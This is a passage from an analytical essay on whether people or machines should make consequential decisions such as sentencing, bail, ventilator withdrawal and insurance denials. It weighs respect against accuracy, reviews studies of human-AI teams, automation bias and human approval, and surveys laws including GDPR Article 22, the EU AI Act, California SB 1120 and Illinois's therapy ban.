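The argument applies well to a woman whose doctor has treated her cancer for ten years and must now decide whether to offer another round of chemotherapy. The doctor knows her, cares what happens to her and will be sad when she dies. A machine with the same records could make the same recommendation for the same reasons, but she would lose something that matters to her. The argument applies less well if the alternative to the machine is a doctor on a night shift whom she has never met.

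A judge is usually a stranger to the defendant, so the burglar cannot appeal to a personal relationship. He could still demand a particular form of responsibility, that someone who takes four years of his life be able to regret it if she is wrong. An unfeeling machine cannot meet that demand. Tasioulas would add that the judge and the burglar do have a relationship, as members of a community who are answerable to the same law. At the trial, the burglar explains why he acted as he did, and the judge has to consider his arguments and give her reasons. A machine could do much of this too, but it couldn't answer to the law as the burglar does, so this version of the argument has the same strengths and weaknesses as the one about role reversal.

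### How much accuracy respect could be worth

We have assumed so far that the judge and the machine are equally accurate. In practice, one of them will probably make fewer errors, and a mistaken decision also wrongs the person it affects. If a man spends an extra year in prison because his judge misread the file, it may not console him to learn that she felt how serious her decision was.

Suppose people make errors in a proportion *h* of cases, and a machine in a smaller proportion *m*. If people decide *N* cases, they make *N*(*h* − *m*) errors that the machine would have avoided. Let *c* be how bad one error is, and *r* how valuable it is for a person to make one of the decisions. Leaving the decisions to people is worthwhile only if *N* × *r* is greater than *N*(*h* − *m*) × *c*, or more simply if

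*r* > (*h* − *m*) × *c*.

Huq cites a study of defendants in domestic violence cases which estimated that relying on a machine's forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who offend again from 20% to 10%. On those figures, leaving the decisions to human judges would mean one more repeat offender for every ten defendants released. To justify that, a human decision would have to be worth at least a tenth as much as preventing one person from offending again. That seems a very large harm to accept in return for human decisions, especially as new victims would suffer it.

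If the machine's error rate were only a tenth of a percentage point lower, using human judges would lead to one more error per thousand decisions. Many people might accept that to have a human make a decision as serious as a prison sentence. Respect is therefore a plausible reason to keep human judges when the machine is slightly more accurate, but a weak one when it is much more accurate.

Refusing on principle to trade respect against errors would not avoid the conflict, because a victim who could have been spared an assault also has a claim to respect. Neither Tasioulas nor Purves and colleagues treat their objections as absolute.

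It also matters who suffers from the errors. The burglar can reasonably accept a slightly greater risk of an excessive sentence in order to have a human judge, because he would serve the sentence himself, but he cannot accept a risk of assault for the person who might be assaulted. So it is easier to justify giving people a choice about their own medical treatment than about bail.

Delay matters too. Tasioulas reports court backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. If the burglar had to wait two years in jail for a human judge when a machine could have given him the same sentence within a week, making him wait might be less respectful than letting the machine sentence him.

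In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most strongly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in fields such as healthcare and transport. Lawmakers may insist on it partly because respect matters more when the stakes are high. But *c* also rises with the stakes, so high stakes alone cannot show that a person should decide.

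### A right to a human decision

Some writers conclude that people have a moral right to a human decision. Such a right could bar machines from making certain decisions, or it could let people opt out of a machine's decision or appeal to a person afterwards. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed some version of this right. A later section covers what existing laws provide.

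Huq argues against the right, although Susienka lists both him and Tasioulas as advocates of it. Huq considers decisions by governments, mostly routine ones with plenty of past data. He asks whether the right can be justified in general by accuracy, people's interest in taking part, the quality of the state's reasons or wider effects on society, and finds none of these sufficient.

Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to support giving everyone in her position access to such a person, but Huq replies that human reviewers also introduce new errors, and that people whom the machine has correctly refused will appeal too, sometimes with false information. In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled that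 federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, a kind of simple algorithm. Huq points out that differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Governments would have to use machines that are trained on sound data and respect due process, privacy and equality. He thinks the main question in Taylor's case is whether the system was flawed, not whether it made an error about her. This seems hasty, because even the best possible system will make some errors, and a person who can show that she is the victim of one has a claim to have it corrected. She therefore has a right to an effective appeal, though a machine could hear it if it would check her evidence more carefully than a human would.

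Huq would exclude machines from decisions with an ethical component, including many that courts now make, because he thinks machines cannot make them well. He wrote in 2020 that he saw no prospect of this changing in the foreseeable future. Language models have since made that forecast look much less certain, even if their moral verdicts are still inconsistent. If machines did become reliable on moral questions, Huq's reason for excluding them would no longer apply.

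Tasioulas's reasons do not depend on machines deciding badly. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he says that people value trial by their peers and democratic self-government even if an expert or a benevolent dictator would decide better. But he leaves open how much weight such values should have against better results. His disagreement with Huq is therefore partly about which decisions they have in mind. Huq's arguments are strong for routine decisions such as benefits claims, where people mostly want the right answer quickly, but weaker for the burglar's sentence, because a sentence also condemns him.

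This suggests a narrower right to a human decision than some advocates want. It would cover decisions that condemn someone or take away something central to their life, and it would usually let the person choose a machine instead. It would be limited where a human decision put other people at much greater risk.

### What people say they want

The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, found that the criminal offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even when they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders were wiser than she acknowledges, because they wanted someone to treat them as rational agents and answer for the decision.

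The best-known research on this subject is *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), in which Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies. Participants disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This dislike was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice was one of the more promising ways to make its involvement acceptable. These findings fit the arguments about respect, but people would also respond this way if they simply doubted that machines were competent. The studies also predate today's language models, which many people consult about personal problems.

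In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people were reluctant to use medical AI even when it performed as well as a human provider, mainly because they worried that it would overlook what was unique about them. This worry resembles Susienka's complaint about statistics, but it is partly a factual belief, and a system that paid close attention to a patient's circumstances might change it.

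People also tend to see human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference that *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* calls the "human-AI fairness gap". In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave litigants a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. The participants were members of the public imagining a case, so they had less at stake than Dhami's offenders.

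People sometimes prefer machines to human decision-makers. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, and takes it as a sign of how far trust between citizens has broken down. People who prefer human decisions also don't always benefit from them. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective system for finding dangerous water pipes after residents objected, and according to Huq the human decisions that replaced it found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Nobody needs recognition respect from whoever chooses where to dig, so Flint's residents seem to have given up accuracy for a human decision that had very little value in this case.

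## Whether human approval keeps a person responsible

The usual compromise between letting a machine decide and keeping it out altogether is human approval, in which the machine proposes a decision and a professional accepts or rejects it. This is supposed to reduce mistakes, because the two can catch each other's errors. It is also supposed to keep someone responsible, because an identifiable, licensed person makes the final decision. An arrangement could easily achieve one of these aims without the other. In medicine, for example, a doctor who accepts every proposal from an excellent system will make few mistakes, but she may have no reasons of her own to give a patient's family. If she instead redoes every assessment and does it badly, she will be fully responsible for her decisions, but more patients will die.

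### Whether people and machines decide better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, much as in human approval.

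The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the machine, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the machine was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. One research team had found both patterns using the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

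Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for disagreeing with the machine, so she will overturn too many correct answers, as in the override arithmetic earlier. This is a problem for human approval, because hospitals have the most reason to adopt a system that already outperforms their doctors.

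Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only a minority of the experiments had tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, but the studies differed in other ways too, so the division of labour may not be the reason.

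Whether these results count against human approval depends on what it is compared with. If a hospital has already ruled out letting the machine act alone, perhaps out of respect for patients, it should compare approval with unaided doctors, and approval will usually look good. But it cannot then tell patients that they are getting the strengths of both doctor and machine, because if the machine is better than the doctors, the doctor's involvement probably causes some extra errors.

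### Trusting the machine too little and too much

An experiment with radiologists shows that an accurate machine can fail to help experts. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; results first reported in 2023) describes how 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. They saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI system's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

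The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their performance on average. Their performance did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the system did not have. So the radiologists had useful information to add, but they combined it badly with the system's estimates.

The radiologists moved towards the system's estimates but gave them too little weight, a mistake called *automation neglect*. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after advice from AI, also found automation neglect. This mistake wastes good advice but cannot by itself make advice harmful. Yet the radiologists did worse with the system's help when the system was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists' second mistake, treating the system's estimate as independent of their own, although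 both came partly from the same X-ray.

The same mistake could be fatal for the man on the ventilator. Suppose half of patients like him never wake up, so the odds against him are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at his brain scan. The scan shows a feature that is three times as common in patients who never wake up as in those who do. The doctor multiplies the odds by three and gets 3 to 1, a 75% chance that he will not wake. The system also reports 75%, but it has read the same scan, so its report adds no new evidence. If she treats the report as an independent second opinion, she counts the scan twice, multiplying by three again to get 9 to 1, or 90%.

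Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the machine alone. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data using a yes-or-no measure of accuracy. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the system and 90.61% with it, a small gain at most. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and among equally accurate ones, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more. This suggests that a good reviewer needs to know how often she is wrong, but hospitals rarely have reason to measure this in their staff.

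Automation bias, the opposite of automation neglect, is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should raise doubt. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that it is especially likely when a system is very reliable, because it is then rational to attend to something else. A doctor who has checked two hundred proposals and found nothing wrong will probably check the next one less carefully. Seeing the machine's output can also influence what people notice. A judge who has seen a high risk score may pay more attention to the facts that support it.

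It can be hard to tell from the outside whether professionals are learning to trust a good system or becoming careless. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, but the number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled, so they may have been looking less carefully.

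Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of whether radiologists still catch the software's mistakes. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. A patient's protection from the software's errors therefore depended partly on who read the scan.

### Feeling responsible

Even if approval doesn't reduce errors, it might be worth having because it keeps a person responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied whether people who supervise a machine at least feel responsible for what it does. Their 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten videos of a delivery drone that flew itself. In each video the drone got into trouble, for instance because of bad weather, and the participant chose how to resolve the situation.

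The screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI assistant had blocked the options it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

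Participants with only one action to choose from made the fastest and most accurate decisions. They also felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups, and felt they had understood less and had less to do with causing it. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with four or six. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the developer, even though participants with one action felt less responsible themselves.

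The accuracy result is less impressive than it sounds because, when the only available action is always correct, a participant can go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. Her involvement can therefore only lower accuracy. Restricting the options improved accuracy only when participants were left with one, and those with two chose no more accurately than those with six.

Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices", options added just to keep supervisors feeling responsible. If a hospital let the doctor choose only between withdrawing the ventilator today and withdrawing it tomorrow, she might feel responsible for the man's death without having any power to prevent it. In the experiment, rejecting every action was a pseudo-choice because doing nothing would not save the drone, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. But a doctor who can only accept or reject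 a proposal to withdraw the ventilator has a real choice, because rejecting it keeps the man alive as long as the hospital respects her decision.

People can also feel responsible without being responsible. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, but participants who had a choice tended to accept some responsibility for it. Conversely, a doctor who signs a proposal without reading it may feel that the machine made the decision, although she is to blame for not reading it.

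Feeling responsible still matters, because people who don't may take less care. But the participants were amateurs supervising an imaginary drone. A doctor who could lose her licence might feel responsible even if the system left her only one option.

### What approval requires

Sterz and colleagues list four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a machine effectively. The first two, *causal power* and *epistemic access*, are close to the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility. The third is *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which a person might lack when exhausted. The fourth is *fitting intentions*. A doctor under pressure to free up beds might meet the first three conditions and still be a poor safeguard for the man on the ventilator.

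They regard the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility, and summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is useful to designers because it means an arrangement that makes a reviewer ineffective may also make it unfair to blame her. But they also treat the three conditions as necessary, which seems too strict. A doctor who comes to work drunk lacks self-control but is still responsible for what she fails to notice.

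Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, consider the whole arrangement, not only the person supervising it. Their *tracking* condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or the facts changed. Suppose the man's wife brings in a letter in which he asked doctors to keep treating him for at least a month. If the system never receives the letter and the doctor sees only an estimate on a screen, the letter makes no difference and the arrangement fails the condition. It could satisfy the condition if either the system or the doctor took the letter into account.

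Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designed or used the system both understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Two people who each meet half of the condition do not satisfy it. For example, a developer may know that the system does badly with kidney failure but think the decision is the hospital's responsibility, while the doctor accepts that she is responsible but knows nothing about the weakness.

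On this account, having someone approve each decision is not enough for meaningful control, and it may not be necessary. The people who meet the conditions could instead be those who designed the system and decided where to use it. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good decisions, since a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may be in full control of it.

### The doctor who approved the withdrawal

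These conditions help with the question left open earlier about the patient whose failing kidneys led the system to mistake the effects of sedatives for brain damage. Suppose the system only proposed withdrawing the ventilator, and the doctor on duty approved the proposal. She had causal power if rejecting it would have kept the ventilator on, but not if rejecting it would only have sent it to a manager who always approved.

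It is harder to say whether she knew enough. She did not know about the system's weakness, but the man's chart recorded both the sedatives and the kidney failure, and an intensive-care doctor should know that together they can make a coma look worse than it is. If she had half an hour and didn't open the chart, she is to blame for not finding out. If the hospital gave her three minutes for each proposal and showed her only the estimate, most of the blame belongs to the managers who set up the review. Even then, she might be at fault for signing proposals she knew she could not assess.

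On Kiener's account, she is answerable in either case, because this time she contributed to the man's death. Human approval therefore helps keep someone answerable, but it does not ensure that the person can give a satisfactory answer. After considering an estimate for three minutes, she could tell the family little more than that the system had proposed the withdrawal and she had seen no reason to object.

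A doctor who examined the man and thought about what he would have wanted could give them reasons of her own. This also seems to make the decision hers in the sense that Susienka thinks respect requires. She need not disagree with the system to show this, but she must have been prepared to reject its proposal if the evidence had been different.

### A second for each claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, an internal system that the American health insurer Cigna used to deny claims with little human review. According to Consumer Action's (2023) summary, an algorithm flagged claims where the test or treatment did not match what Cigna considered acceptable for the diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without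 reading them* reports more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica that the company also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

If the reports are accurate, the doctors could stop a denial but knew almost nothing about the patients, so they could not have given any patient a medical reason beyond the algorithm's. Their approval did little to prevent errors, and patients were unlikely to get errors corrected later. PBS News Hour reported that customers appealed only about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that American insurers issued in 2021.

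The speed of the reviews does not excuse the doctors. They must have known that they were not reading the files, so they share the blame for wrongful denials with the managers who ran the system. Human approval did keep people responsible in this case, but it is hard to see how that helped the patients. The approval may even have done harm by making an automatic denial look like a doctor's considered opinion.

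### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The person supervising a machine sometimes gets more blame than she deserves. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for an accident although she had limited control over the system that caused it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

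One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched off. One of the pilots then raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes. A typical report mentioned further down that Airbus had already recognised a problem with the sensors and begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

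Elish acknowledges that the pilots made mistakes, but argues that the blame did not reflect how many other people had influenced the outcome. She saw the same pattern in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the collision, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. But the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

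Operators do not always become crumple zones, taking the blame for a machine's failure. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the software and the manufacturer. Patients' complaints of pain were the operators' only sign that anything was wrong. Elish adds that investigators had worked out the cause before most of the public heard about the accidents.

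This contrast suggests that human approval could make a doctor more likely to become a crumple zone. Her signature on the proposal makes it look as if she could easily have prevented the man's death, even if she had only three minutes to review it and no access to his chart. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, similarly warns that people tend to blame the operator nearest the system unless an organisation explicitly assigns accountability to particular roles. A hospital could reduce this risk by stating in advance what its managers will answer for, such as the time allowed for each review and the choice of patients.

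### Requiring a person without checking that it works

Many governments require human oversight of algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents and argued that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that by assuming people can, the policies give officials a "false sense of security" about using flawed algorithms and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to the staff who operate the algorithms.

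Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would make it harder to excuse a bad system by adding a person to it. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

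Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight itself. They point to cases where operators caught a machine's errors, and to research on what helps. Training that includes examples of the machine's mistakes can help people notice them. People are also less influenced by the machine if they have to think about the case before seeing its answer, although they tend to like such systems less. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, add that supervisors may be more motivated to do the job well if it is satisfying and they can see that it matters.

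Some systems instead narrow the options a person can choose from. The machine produces a set of answers that very probably includes the correct one. If the set contains only one answer, the machine acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues report that this has improved accuracy on certain tasks. But participants in the drone experiment did not benefit from a shorter list, so a hospital could not assume that its doctors would.

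The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explaining the machine's output made no significant difference, whereas their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger improvements over people working alone. Green is therefore right that a hospital should have to show that its own arrangement for human approval works. It could mix proposals that experts know to be wrong into a set of simulated cases and count how many of them the doctors reject. It should also count how many correct proposals they reject, since a doctor could catch every error by rejecting everything.

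Reviewing each decision is especially difficult with AI agents, which can take many small actions in an hour. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while looking only for overall patterns may reveal harm too late. They propose that people also set rules before the agent acts, including rules about when it must stop and ask, and revise these rules after inspecting what it did. Whoever sets the rules is then strictly answerable for the results, in Kiener's sense.

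The ward system could use such rules too. Senior doctors could block it from proposing withdrawal while sedatives might still be affecting a patient, which would have protected the man even if his doctor was in a hurry. Rules like this cover only the dangers someone has thought of, so a doctor would still have to look for anything unusual. But she would have fewer proposals to review and could spend longer on each.

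## Which decisions the law reserves for people

A legislature that wanted to keep people in charge of decisions like withdrawing a ventilator could ban hospitals from letting a machine decide, require a doctor to review whatever the machine proposes, or allow any software and hold the doctor liable for the result. A ban guarantees that a person decides, even where the machine would have decided better. Required review is meant to catch errors, though the evidence in the previous section suggests that it often doesn't. Liability gives the family someone to sue, but a doctor can be liable without really having made the decision. Laws often combine these approaches.

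### The European rule on automated decisions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. A machine may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

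The autonomous version of the ward system would have trouble meeting these conditions. The man is unconscious, so he cannot consent, and no contract with him requires a machine to decide whether he lives. A European hospital would therefore need a law authorising the system. Because the system uses health data, that law would also have to serve a substantial public interest.

In the approval version, a doctor signs each withdrawal, so the decision does not look solely automated. If any signature were enough, organisations could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

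### When a score is already the decision

A similar problem arose in Germany when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

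The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret the article.

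In Moor's terms, SCHUFA had no power to refuse the loan. The court considered what settled the outcome in practice rather than who had formal authority. By the same reasoning, if a hospital's doctors approve nearly every proposal, the proposals might already count as decisions. But a high approval rate alone would not show this, because the doctors may have examined every patient and agreed, so a court would have to find out what they did before they signed.

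The ruling mostly protects answerability, since it gives people like OQ a right to meaningful information about the logic behind their scores. It also promotes accuracy, because where a national law authorises automated decisions, the CJEU requires safeguards that include sound statistical methods, measures to minimise errors, protection against discrimination and human intervention. These safeguards come close to combining the right to a human decision with Huq's alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

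The United Kingdom has since replaced Article 22 with its own *Automated individual decision-making* provisions, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". That wording deals more directly with people who sign decisions without reading them, although courts will have to decide how much involvement is meaningful.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their common position on the package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm NautaDutilh points out in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the existing rules remain fully in force until the EU's institutions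 settle a final text. Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 does not protect a patient whose doctor really does make the decision but relies on a badly designed system. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers such cases, because it applies to "high-risk" systems whether they advise or decide. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

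None of this applies yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and the courts. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably include the ward system.

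The European Union will apply the rules to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that installed the ward system in early 2028 and left its design alone might never have to meet Article 14.

The requirements resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues describe, especially knowledge and the power to intervene, so they are more likely than a signature alone to make the reviewer a fitting target of blame. But a well-designed system doesn't guarantee good oversight, since the hospital might still give the doctor only three minutes for each patient. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether such a hospital has given her real authority.

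### Decisions closed to machines

California has gone further for decisions about whether treatment is medically necessary, which insurers often make before paying for it. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The law, which its sponsor called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It also bans using AI tools to "deny, delay or modify" care on those grounds, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2024). *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024) explains that software may still help with the review.

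This ban targets refusals rather than approvals. That makes sense if going without necessary treatment usually harms a patient more than an unnecessary payment harms an insurer. A similar weighting of harms could justify a doctor in cancelling withdrawals even when most of her cancellations were mistaken.

The law also requires the software to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. No tool can predict anything about a patient without data on other people, so in practice the software must consider her records as well. That should prevent some errors, such as refusing a test because it is unusual for a diagnosis when her file shows why she needs it.

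SB 1120 would clearly forbid an insurer to let an algorithm issue denials by itself. It is less clear how much the law would have helped patients in a case like Cigna's, where doctors reportedly signed denials without reading them. That practice looks unlawful under SB 1120, because such doctors have hardly determined anything. But the insurer would have a physician's decision on record for every case, so a regulator would have to check how long the doctors spent and what they opened. Without such checks, the law would ensure little more than that a physician's name appears on the denial letter.

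Illinois reserves more of a profession's work for people. *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, bans anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Psychologists, social workers, counsellors and other therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. They may let it draft a treatment plan only if they review and approve the plan. These limits do not cover physicians, because the Act excludes them from its definition of licensed professionals. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

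Therapeutic communication includes offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress, so a clinic could not offer clients a modern version of Weizenbaum's ELIZA. However, the Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. The Act may therefore not protect a grieving man who confides in a general-purpose chatbot, even if he relies on it as much as a client relies on a therapist.

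The Illinois General Assembly said the ban was meant to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. That is a concern about the quality of care, yet the ban makes no exception for a system that proves as good as a therapist. The ban is easier to defend on the ground that therapy is a relationship, as Semler might argue. If the only aim is to protect clients from bad treatment, the state should be willing to reconsider once there is good evidence about particular systems.

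Therapists may use AI for supporting tasks such as keeping notes, if they retain "full responsibility" for what it produces. Suppose the software leaves a client's remark about suicide out of the notes and the therapist doesn't notice. The Act can make her legally answerable for the mistake simply by assigning her responsibility for it, but whether she is to blame still depends on whether she should have noticed.

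### Risk scores in court

American courts have been more permissive about software. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced to six years for attempting to flee the police challenged his sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score, an estimate of how likely he was to reoffend. He argued that he could not test the score's scientific validity because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. He also objected that the calculation took account of his sex.

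The court upheld the sentence, but "we do so by circumscribing its [the score's] use", Justice Ann Walsh Bradley said, as reported in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. Judges may not let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Each score must also come with written warnings to the judge. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, these cover the method's secrecy and its lack of validation for Wisconsin. The justices also noted concerns about how the scores correlate with race.

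*Loomis* and the SCHUFA case both involved a secret score and a company that left the final decision to someone else, but the courts applied different tests. The European judges asked how much the score determined the outcome in practice. The Wisconsin court found it enough that the judge had other reasons for the decision. equivant, the company behind COMPAS, stresses in its statement *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the score was not determinative because independent factors supported it.

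The Wisconsin test is much easier to pass. A judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find something else in the file that supports a long sentence, and may not know how much the score influenced her. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

The ruling makes the judge somewhat answerable to the defendant, who hears reasons that the judge is prepared to give as her own. It does much less to make her decision accurate, because a judge who is warned that nobody has validated a score knows to be careful with it, but not whether this defendant's score is too high or too low.

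Guidance to judges also relies on personal responsibility. The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023. It allows judges to use AI for some tasks, such as summarising text, and makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name. But unlike most professionals, judges generally can't be sued over their decisions. If a judge relies carelessly on a machine, the person she sentences can appeal but cannot claim damages from her.

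### Liability whatever the tool

Lawyers and doctors have no such protection. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and for standing by those decisions after the court questioned them. The judge saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Existing law was enough, because the duty to check applies whatever the source of a mistake.

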